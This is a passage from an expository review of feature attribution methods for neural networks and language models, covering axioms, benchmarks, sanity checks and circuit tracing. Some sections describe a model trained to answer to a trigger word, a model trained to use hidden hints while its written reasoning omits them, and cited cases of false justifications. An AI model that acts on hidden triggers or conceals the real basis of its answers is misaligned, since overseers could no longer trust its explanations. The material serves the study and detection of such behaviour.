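With only one feature, completeness determines the score, so the score is 0 for both models. If a rule outputs "rises" with probability p when the score is 0, it is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p, which is no better than guessing.

Scores other than 0 can mislead too. Suppose a third model's output is −5 at the baseline, rises to 0.2 when the feature is 0.8, then falls to 0 when the feature is 1 and keeps falling. The feature's score is 5. If the output is risk and the feature is credit use, cutting credit use from 1 to 0.9 would raise the risk by 0.1, though a borrower would probably take the score as a reason to use a bit less credit. In general, changing a model's output at the baseline can give the feature any score without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

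Linearity extends this to several features. If a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, we can score each function separately and add the results. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to the features a function doesn't use, so its one feature gets the whole change in that function between the baseline and the input. We can then adjust each function at points away from the input so that a rising model and a falling model get the same score for every feature.

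The result concerns response, meaning how the output would change if the input changed. Satisfying the axioms is a disadvantage for a method that is meant to measure this. Completeness makes the scores depend on the output at the baseline, which may be unrelated to how the model behaves near the input. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and it immediately distinguishes the models in the table.

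### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about all piecewise linear models doesn't show how often trained networks behave like these examples. One task was recourse, where the user works out how changing a feature would affect the output. The other was identifying spurious features, which requires determining whether the output depends on a feature for inputs near the one being explained.

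Plain gradients did better than the complete and linear methods in some comparisons, but every method was close to chance in others. The first result fits the theorem, since a gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. The second suggests that giving up the axioms isn't enough to make a method useful. A gradient is the slope at a single point, and the slope can change before the feature has moved far enough to matter in practice.

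They recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than elaborate attribution methods. In the one-feature example, running the model at 1 and at 1.2 settles the question. A borrower with two attribution scores could also settle it, because with the same baseline the first model scores 0 at 1 and 0.2 at 1.2. The theorem concerns what someone can infer from the scores for a single input.

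### How much the theorem counts against the scores

One reply is that the theorem describes a worst case, as Bilodeau and colleagues say themselves. A rule could fail on a few contorted models and still be right about nearly every model a bank would use. They also give an average-case result, but any average depends on how common each kind of model is. For trained networks, finding that out takes experiments like theirs.

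The worst case does matter if nobody knows what kind of model they are dealing with. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this dependence on background knowledge precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a set of functions that the model could be and keep only those that give the observed output for the input. They then use the explanation to rule out any function that would have had a different one. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well the best function in the set can match random labels.

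If the model must be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if it can also have steep, tiny wiggles, the gradient at a point depends on the wiggle there and gives no information about the overall slope. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take the function that best matches some random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the input until it has the reported gradient. Its values at the labelled points stay the same, so the functions consistent with that gradient can match random labels as well as the full set could.

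By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. But SHAP scores are informative about shallow trees, and gradients about functions with limited steepness and curvature. So completeness and linearity can't fully explain why local scores reveal so little, since a method that breaks these axioms is also uninformative when the model could be almost anything.

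Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability around the input. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. Their conclusion is too strong for some questions. An auditor may only need to know whether the model uses a feature, and a nonzero SHAP score against a fixed baseline shows that it does, even if the set of models consistent with that score is as complex as the set before the score was known.

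The other reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that SHAP and Integrated Gradients weren't designed to report small changes. They compare an input with a baseline, and since the output of each model in the table is the same at 0 and 1, a score of 0 is correct. This reply is right about what the scores mean, but it also implies that they can't be relied on to predict the effects of small changes, and people use them for that. A borrower who asks what would happen after paying off part of a credit card is asking about a change from the present record. Anyone who describes a high-scoring feature as one to improve is also making a claim about such a change.

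Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives very simple functions, with a single group of correlated features, that no list of separate feature scores can describe accurately. It recommends scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (carry nearly the same information), no ranking can be faithful, stable across models and complete at once. It proposes combining scores from several models, which helps someone studying the data more than someone who has to explain the one model that made a decision.

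### Planting the answer in the data

To check whether scores identify the features a model relies on, a researcher has to know which features those are. Zhou, Booth and colleagues give the example of X-ray images from two hospitals, one of which is a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its images. A network might learn to detect cancer from the timestamp or from the medical signs, so a low score for the timestamp could be right or wrong.

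Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) remove this ambiguity in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by altering the data before training. They first keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random and the original images contain no information about them. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network can now beat chance only by using the artefact, so one that gets over 95 percent of new images right must be relying on it almost entirely.

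This is stricter than some earlier designs. In a 2020 study, for example, researchers gave pictures of dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate network must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify them accurately from the animals alone. They also count the whole area where an artefact could appear, because a network can correctly use a missing watermark as a sign of the negative class.

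They trained 100 image classifiers to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of artefact: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70 percent of networks that were over 95 percent accurate, they calculated what share of the total score, ignoring signs, fell in the area of the artefact. The share should have been close to 100 percent, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent in areas that covered 40 percent of the image, compared with about 40 percent for random scores.

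The errors would also cause problems in practice. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer. SHAP was better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see. A network must have been relying more on its artefact as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently with accuracy.

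The results may understate how good the scores were. A little noise on each of an image's thousands of pixels can add up to a large share of the total, even if the highest scores are in the right place. The bird's shape can also slightly change a network's confidence without changing its answer. SHAP would then be right to give the shape some credit for the output, even though the shape doesn't affect accuracy.

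Zhou and colleagues also compared the scores with the Shapley axioms. They treated the artefact and the original image as two players, with the network's accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the artefact alone, at most r with the original image alone, and 1 with both. The artefact's Shapley value is therefore at least (1.5 − r)/2. The two players' values sum to 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r. If r is 0.8, the artefact should get at least 70 percent of the total.

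In 120 further runs with r between 0.5 and 1, SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as r rose. No method, including SHAP, showed this pattern for other artefacts. Zhou and colleagues are concerned that so many methods are inconsistent with the Shapley axioms, but that doesn't quite describe the problem with SHAP. Exact SHAP scores satisfy the axioms, but they divide up the output for one image, while this test divides up accuracy over a dataset. The two games have different value functions, and the axioms don't require the resulting scores to match.

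This test concerns dependence, the weakest sense of "reasoning". SHAP, the only one of the five methods with a uniqueness theorem, performed best, which is some evidence in its favour. But its success varied with the kind of artefact, and the axioms don't explain that variation because they are the same for watermarks and blurring.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which determine how much a language network draws on each word. Many people read these weights as importance scores. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97 percent accurate, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and got only 8.6 percent of the attention. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" of any attribution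 method on a network that has to use known features before trusting the method on a real network.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Many other benchmarks plant the answer in the data without ensuring that the network learns it. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests SHAP on three synthetic datasets in which most of the features are noise. SHAP put 16 percent of its total score on noise features in the first dataset, 41 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. But the scores treated as correct come from the formula that generated the labels, and the networks hadn't learned that formula perfectly. They classified about 92, 85 and 84 percent of the test examples correctly. A network that has overfitted its training data may use the noise features, and SHAP's scores for them would then reflect what the network does.

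Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this problem by building small networks by hand, so that the mechanism is known exactly. Each network has one simple behaviour, much as a programmer's unit test checks one function. They derive the correct scores by resetting inputs to a baseline. These are the average squared errors on five of the networks:

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
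|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

The axioms don't predict these results well. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance but has the same errors as Integrated Gradients. LIME has no uniqueness theorem but does better than KernelSHAP on all four of the harder networks. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them must come from how they estimate them. All the methods are accurate on the weighted sum, where their definitions agree.

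Cancellation is a useful case because the axioms allow several answers. Lee and colleagues describe a medical model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The function ReLU(x − 10c) is a simple example of this pattern, with c cancelling x. Its output is 0 both at the baseline, where x and c are 0, and at the input, where they are 1.

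Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 because the output is 0 everywhere on the straight line between the two points. The Shapley value gives x a score of 1/2 and c a score of −1/2 because, when x is added first, it raises the output to 1, and adding c then lowers it back to 0. Both pairs of scores add up to 0, as completeness requires. Only the Shapley scores show that c cancelled the effect of x, which may be why Shapley sampling did best on that network.

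The benchmark also revealed a programming fault, which no theorem about the method could have detected. On a network with irrelevant inputs, a popular software library's implementation of DeepLIFT had a very large error. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied a normalising step as DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended.

For language models, they trained a small version of Llama to reply with one fixed token whenever a certain trigger word was in the prompt. They then measured the share of the score that went to the trigger word. They made two versions, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its ability at other tasks. These are the average shares:

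| Method | Less reliable trigger | More reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The simplest method, which doesn't satisfy completeness in general, did best. The two methods with the best-known uniqueness theorems came last. Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients fails because it needs inputs halfway between the prompt and the baseline, and text has no halfway point between two words.

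Removing one token at a time had an advantage in this test, because a trigger word is by definition a word whose removal changes the response. This method would fail if the prompt contained the trigger twice, since either copy would be enough to produce the response. But the Shapley value would work just as well for an ideal trigger. If the output depended only on whether the trigger was present, every other word would be a dummy and the trigger would get the whole score, even if the scores were estimated from a single random order of the words.

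The figure of 0.67 therefore suggests that other words did affect the output in some of the partial prompts that Shapley sampling creates. If so, the scores partly measured how the model responds to broken sentences. That is a real fact about the function, but it is hardly what someone wants to know when they ask why the model gave its reply to the full prompt.

Some results in the same benchmark are better for attribution. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information, Integrated Gradients put 95 percent of its score on the shape for one type of network. When the backgrounds were correlated with the labels, so that using them could help the network, the share fell to 53 percent. The scores therefore responded to a change in what the network had learned to rely on. The share also fell, from 96 to 50 percent,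 for gradient times input, a simpler method that doesn't satisfy completeness, so the axioms weren't needed for this success.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test attribution scores is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether the scores change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and others replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. A saliency map is a picture of the attribution scores for an image. Some methods produced nearly the same map for a network with random weights as for a trained one. These included guided backpropagation, which filters the gradient as it passes back through the network. The plain gradient passed the tests.

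The forum post *EIS IV* notes that some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a neural network. Such a map looks convincing because it outlines the object, and people expect a good classifier to respond to the object. The post also says that when researchers tested whether attribution methods help predict a network's responses, some methods usually failed and others succeeded only occasionally.

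An axiomatic method such as Integrated Gradients can still produce a map that reflects the image rather than what the network learned. Its formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so an all-black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the network's weights are. A bright bird against a dark sky will therefore produce a bird-shaped map even if the gradients are noise. The axioms still hold in this case because they apply to any well-behaved function, including a network with random weights.

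Later papers questioned what the 2018 test establishes. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of images confounds the results. If a picture shows one prominent object and little else, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so two similar maps could both be accurate. Binder and others showed in 2023 that maps of pure noise do very well on such tests because they look different every time. They also pointed out that if only the upper layers are randomized, the most active units in the layers below are still likely to have a large effect on the output, so a correct explanation shouldn't change completely.

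Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing it is strong evidence against the method only if the two networks depend on different parts of the image. The test still helps researchers avoid mistaking a recognisable picture for a discovery about what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey recommend that attribution studies report a check with a randomised model.

### The dead salmon

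In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem.

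For their own version of the salmon experiment, they used BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the internal activity for each sentence. Several of the main patterns in that activity were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, also predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still produced different activity, which a probe can learn to use.

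These results come from correlations and probes and don't involve attribution scores. They bear on claims about a network's internal computation, where a successful probe can tempt people to conclude that the network represents sentiment. The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is more general. Researchers choose a number, T, that measures how well an explanation fits. They calculate T for the trained network and for B copies with random weights, using the same method each time. The p-value is

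p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose T is the share of the score that falls on a planted watermark, and 2 of 99 random networks have a T at least as high as the trained network's. Then p is 3/100, so a result this good would be unusual for a network that had learned nothing.

One experiment applied the test to probes, using 20 copies of BERT with random weights and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result misses the usual 5 percent threshold if even one random network does as well as the trained one. The test may therefore have missed some real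 differences, and the trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

For attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest that T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the inputs. But if the trained network and the random copies were all linear, SHAP scores could match those effects perfectly in every network. The p-value would then be 1, even though every score was right. The test can show that a result depends on training, but a method can describe a function accurately and still fail it. The share of the score on a planted feature is a better choice for T, because a random network has not learned that feature.

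Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead-salmon results "a very low bar". In their view, the deeper cause of these results is that several incompatible explanations can often fit the same observations, and comparing a network with random copies doesn't remove that ambiguity.

Simpler controls can also change a conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a language model's internal activity. For 100 sentences, it compares each feature's SHAP score with the effect of switching that feature off. Scores calculated for each sentence seemed to predict the size of the effects much better than scores averaged over many sentences.

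That advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. Switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so the sentence-level scores had done better mostly because they indicated which features were active, which can be seen without SHAP. The sentence-level scores were still better at predicting whether switching a feature off would raise or lower the output. This is compatible with the theorem about rising and falling models, which concerns small steps away from the input. Switching a feature off instead returns it to a baseline, and SHAP scores describe that kind of change.

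## Attribution scores for the reasoning of language models

In Lee and colleagues' trigger-word test, the model's whole reply was one fixed token. Most current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, one at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the input for all later steps.

To get a single number to explain, researchers usually keep the response fixed and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the response. This total, the response's log-probability, rises when a prompt makes the response more likely.

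### When output becomes input

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "She gives away 2 pens and counts the rest". The model writes a third sentence, "3 × 4 = 12 pens", and then the answer, 10. Suppose also that it gets 10 by subtracting 2 from the 12 in the third sentence.

If we keep the written sentence and remove the one about boxes, the answer is still 10. A method that scores only the prompt's direct effect on the answer will give the boxes sentence nothing. But if we remove that sentence and let the model write again, it has no way to reach 12, and the answer will be wrong. The table counts the answer 10 as 1 and any other answer as 0:

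| Prompt sentences present | Written sentence kept | Model writes again |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Boxes only | 0 | 0 |
| Giving away only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley score of boxes** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Shapley score of giving away** | 1 | 1/2 |

Both columns satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. Someone must also choose, as part of the value function, whether the model rewrites its reasoning. A third option is to explain the whole response, including the written sentence. The boxes sentence then gets credit for making "3 × 4 = 12" likely, which is credit for the working, not the answer.

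### Chaining scores through the written text

One way to recover the indirect influence is to score how much each sentence the model writes depends on everything before it, and then combine the scores. CAGE, the version in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), can use any existing attribution method for the individual scores. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the scores behind each written sentence add up to 1. To calculate a prompt sentence's influence on the answer, it multiplies the scores along each path between them and adds up the products.

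In the pens example, suppose the written sentence gets 0.9 of its score from the sentence about boxes and 0.1 from the sentence about giving pens away. The answer gets 0.6 of its score from the written sentence and 0.4 directly from the sentence about giving pens away. CAGE gives the boxes sentence 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the other sentence 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

These scores are shares that add up to 1 even if the prompt makes almost no difference to the answer, so they don't satisfy completeness. Removing negative scores breaks linearity and hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. The multiplication can also break the dummy axiom. Suppose the prompt includes the instruction "Write the working in capital letters". The instruction changes the written sentence, and the written sentence affects the answer, so CAGE can give the instruction a positive score even though the answer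 is 10 with or without it. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not an interpretation of the model's internal computation.

The test of chaining used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. It measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Chaining raised coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40 percent on average. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458, and the highest coverage was 0.635. This is a clear improvement over ignoring the written text, but the relevant sentences are the ones a person would need to solve the problem, and nobody checked whether the model used all of them or used them equally.

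In another task, the model had to list three of the five facts in a prompt. When Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the second and third facts it listed, the first one also received a share of the attribution. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. The score is consistent with that interpretation, but it would look the same if the model had just copied the format of its first line.

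*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends chaining to models that read images. In one example, the important clue is a police officer's cap. Direct scores ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second. To compare image patches with words, the paper's method, VTRACE, measures how much the response's log-probability falls when it masks the image, the text or both. It then uses a two-player Shapley value to split the fall from masking both into an image share and a text share. Shapley's theorem covers only this split, not the scores of individual patches, which come from a separate calculation based on attention.

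### Scores that add up to a measured change

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a quantity that anyone with the model can measure. They compute the model's log-probability for the same stored response twice, first with the original prompt and then with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by the token that normally marks the end of a text. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the total to divide among the tokens.

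DeltaTrace works backwards through the network one operation at a time, as training does with gradients. For each operation, it uses the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs. This slope accounts for the change exactly, whereas a gradient only approximates the effect of a large change. When an operation multiplies two numbers that both changed, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. Suppose the first number rises from 1 to 3 and the second from 2 to 4, so the product rises from 2 to 12. DeltaTrace credits the first number with its change times the average of the second, 2 × 3 = 6, and the second with 2 × 2 = 4. For a single product, these are also the Shapley values.

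DeltaTrace satisfies completeness because each operation passes on exactly the amount it receives, so the token scores add up to the measured difference. A token gets a negative score if it made the response less likely. DeltaTrace also satisfies linearity when separate networks feed into a weighted sum.

The rule violates the other axioms when one product feeds into another. Take x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the rule gives the three inputs scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The scores change although the function is the same, which violates implementation invariance, and they are unequal although the inputs are interchangeable, which violates symmetry. The rule also violates the dummy axiom, because a network that computed the product both ways and subtracted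 the second result from the first would always output 0, but x₁ would score −1/4 and x₃ would score 1/4. Language models contain chains of products, though the example doesn't show how much this matters in practice.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Their main test replaces the highest-scoring tokens in 20 steps and plots the response's log-probability as it falls. A faster fall leaves a smaller area under the curve, which is better. DeltaTrace had the smallest area on 10 tasks. On a set of maths problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best method.

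They also hid key sentences in long texts and checked what share of those sentences' tokens were among the top-scoring 10 percent. When the question asked for two items, DeltaTrace found 67 percent of those tokens and the next best method found 47 percent. When it asked for eight, the figures were 14 and 8 percent. On the tasks that asked for several different keys, DeltaTrace found more of the hidden sentences than the rival method FlashTrace but did worse in the deletion test. With eight keys, the areas were 0.429 for DeltaTrace and 0.352 for FlashTrace. Since the two tests rank the methods in opposite orders, they can't be measuring the same kind of reliance.

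### Shapley values when the model answers at random

Shapley's theorem assumes that every subset of features, here every partial prompt, has one fixed value. But language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same partial prompt can produce a different response each time. Naudot and colleagues work out what happens to the axioms when the value varies. Their method, llmSHAP, has the model write a new response for every partial prompt, so its scores include influence that passes through the written text.

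With two features, a and b, each partial prompt enters the calculation twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the prompt with only a scores 0.6 when the program calculates a's contribution and 0.8 when it calculates b's. The two values should cancel, but they leave half their difference, and the total comes out 0.1 too low even if every other value stays the same. Naudot and colleagues compare four ways to calculate the scores:

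| Calculation | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new response every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, each response stored and reused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window of features | No | No | Yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

Two entries in the first row are weaker than they look. Naudot and colleagues count the dummy axiom as satisfied because a feature would score zero if adding it never changed the observed values. When responses are random, those values will usually change even if the feature is irrelevant, so it will usually get a small nonzero score. Similarly, two features that play the same role will usually get slightly different scores.

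Storing each response restores the axioms, but only for one random table of values. Another run would produce another table with its own unique Shapley values. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing responses can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several responses for each partial prompt gives steadier scores, but the total is still not exact, though its error shrinks as the number of responses grows.

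The sliding window saves time by varying only a few neighbouring features while the others stay in the prompt. The paper's counterexample has four features, scores that should add up to 2, and a window of two features. The paper calculates its printed scores without the features that are supposed to stay in the prompt. With those included, the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25. The paper's conclusion still holds because the first and third features are interchangeable but get different scores.

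Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They judged each faster calculation by how closely its scores matched the Shapley values in the first row. Reusing stored responses gave the most stable match, and removing one symptom at a time gave an erratic one. The experiment shows which faster calculations approximate the Shapley value, but it provides no evidence that the Shapley value is a good measure of what the model relied on, since it uses that value as the standard.

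### Judging masking by masking

Most of these evaluations depend on removing tokens, and so do many of the methods. The overlap is easiest to see in AttriCoT, a method for scoring the sentences of a written chain of thought from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). By default, AttriCoT removes one sentence at a time and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. The test then removes the highest-ranked sentences together, up to 20 percent of the preceding ones, and measures the same fall in likelihood. When the test removes only one sentence, no ranking can beat AttriCoT's, because AttriCoT has already measured which removal causes the largest fall.

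The test isn't completely circular, because single removals can miss the effect of two sentences that state the same fact. AttriCoT's success on larger removals shows that single removals are a reasonable guide to joint ones. On one set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 with one model, against 196 for its closest rival (higher is better). With a second model, the scores were 167 and 161. On logic puzzles, the rival scored slightly higher with the second model.

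DeltaTrace has a similar advantage. It explains the effect of replacing tokens with the end-of-text token, and the deletion test makes the same replacement and scores the same stored response. The version of Integrated Gradients that Walker and Ewetz tested also uses that token as its baseline. The results show which method best predicts the effects of this particular replacement. Some of those effects may come from the model's response to damaged text, as with the broken sentences in the trigger-word test.

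Other tests favour particular axioms. Sarpong and Commey point out that some researchers measure faithfulness by completeness itself, so any method that satisfies the axiom passes trivially. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal tests can also be unfair when they remove more information for one method than for another, and proposes correcting for the expected loss.

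*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores prompt tokens without damaging the text. The method calculates how likely the response would be if one prompt token were unknown. It does this by averaging the response's probability over every token that could have filled the position, weighting each by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's actual probability to this average. A token that makes no difference scores zero, but the scores don't add up to a fixed total. Shilpika and colleagues say explicitly that the score isn't an account of the model's decision process.

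Averaging could also make a deletion test less circular. If DeltaTrace's rankings still did well when the test replaced words with plausible alternatives, the end-of-text token would be a less likely explanation for the result. Liang and colleagues' search for hidden sentences does not depend on masking, but it assumes that the model used the sentences the researchers planted.

### Scores for internal parts

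The methods above all score text, but researchers at Anthropic assign scores to parts of the network. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention, which moves information between token positions, and blocks of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the neuron blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". They call these units features, which here means something inside the network rather than an input.

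A replacement model is the original network with the transcoder in place of its neuron blocks. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7 percent of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion adjustable values, but it used different prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

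To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement exact for that prompt. They hold the attention pattern and the factors that rescale the network's activity at their original values, and add an error term at each layer and token position to correct the transcoder's errors. One feature's contribution to another is then the first feature's activity times a fixed weight, and the contributions add up to the receiving feature's total input. An attribution graph draws the features as points and the contributions as arrows.

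The graph therefore satisfies a kind of completeness at every feature. Because the contributions are linear, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also agree on them. Ameisen and colleagues say that freezing attention makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". This is true of the replacement model, which computes a different function from the original network.

The sums would be exact however bad the transcoder was, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also explains, the error terms absorb whatever it misses. Even if the transcoder's features did nothing, the error terms would supply the whole output of every neuron block and the replacement would still match perfectly. The share of influence on the output that starts in error terms is more informative than the exact match. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence traced back to the prompt's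 tokens and the rest started in error terms. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost everything on the scrambled tokens was error, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

Even if the errors were small, the scores might not describe the model's reasoning, because the transcoder can compute the right values through different steps. Its features can write directly to every later layer, so it can skip steps that the original network takes. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a transcoder that handles each layer separately gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduces the problem in a small logical network whose steps are known. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums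 of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour. The training penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that matching outputs tests behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. Implementation-invariant scores have the same limit. Attribution graphs have an advantage over these scores because researchers can go back and change the original network.

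In one such intervention, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature for Texas and inserted one for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, was adding 36 and 59. The graph showed one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit the same. But when they reversed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic would give.

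Across many pairs of features, the graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching off the earlier feature. Predictions for the next layer were fairly accurate, but errors built up over later layers. These results are good evidence that the graphs include parts that matter in the original network. They are weaker evidence about the details, because the case studies usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers where the effect was largest.

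The interventions also kept attention frozen, and attention can be the most important part of the computation. For example, the model correctly chose (B), 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(B)", but this doesn't explain how the model picked 1945 over the other dates.

A graph can still be useful for some purposes without accurately describing the mechanism. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for patterns that separate sound steps from faulty ones. A test on new examples can establish whether the patterns do separate them.

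### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

A model's written reasoning may not accurately describe its computation, so reading it may not show how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which models ignored changes to their input or gave false justifications for answers that had come from a hint. They also cite evidence that larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones, and that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks.

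Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small model to use hidden hints in multiple-choice questions. It got 98 percent right with the hints and 38 percent without them, but its written reasoning never mentioned a hint. They built this behaviour deliberately, so the result shows only that it is possible. Even a crude attribution score, such as the drop in accuracy without the hints, detects an influence that the model's explanation leaves out.

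Written reasoning can also continue after it has largely stopped affecting the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had helped. In most of these, a single sentence moved the model from having no settled answer to its final answer. This typically happened after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning with Google's Gemma 4, and after 43 to 68 percent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to express doubt and recheck their work, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed.

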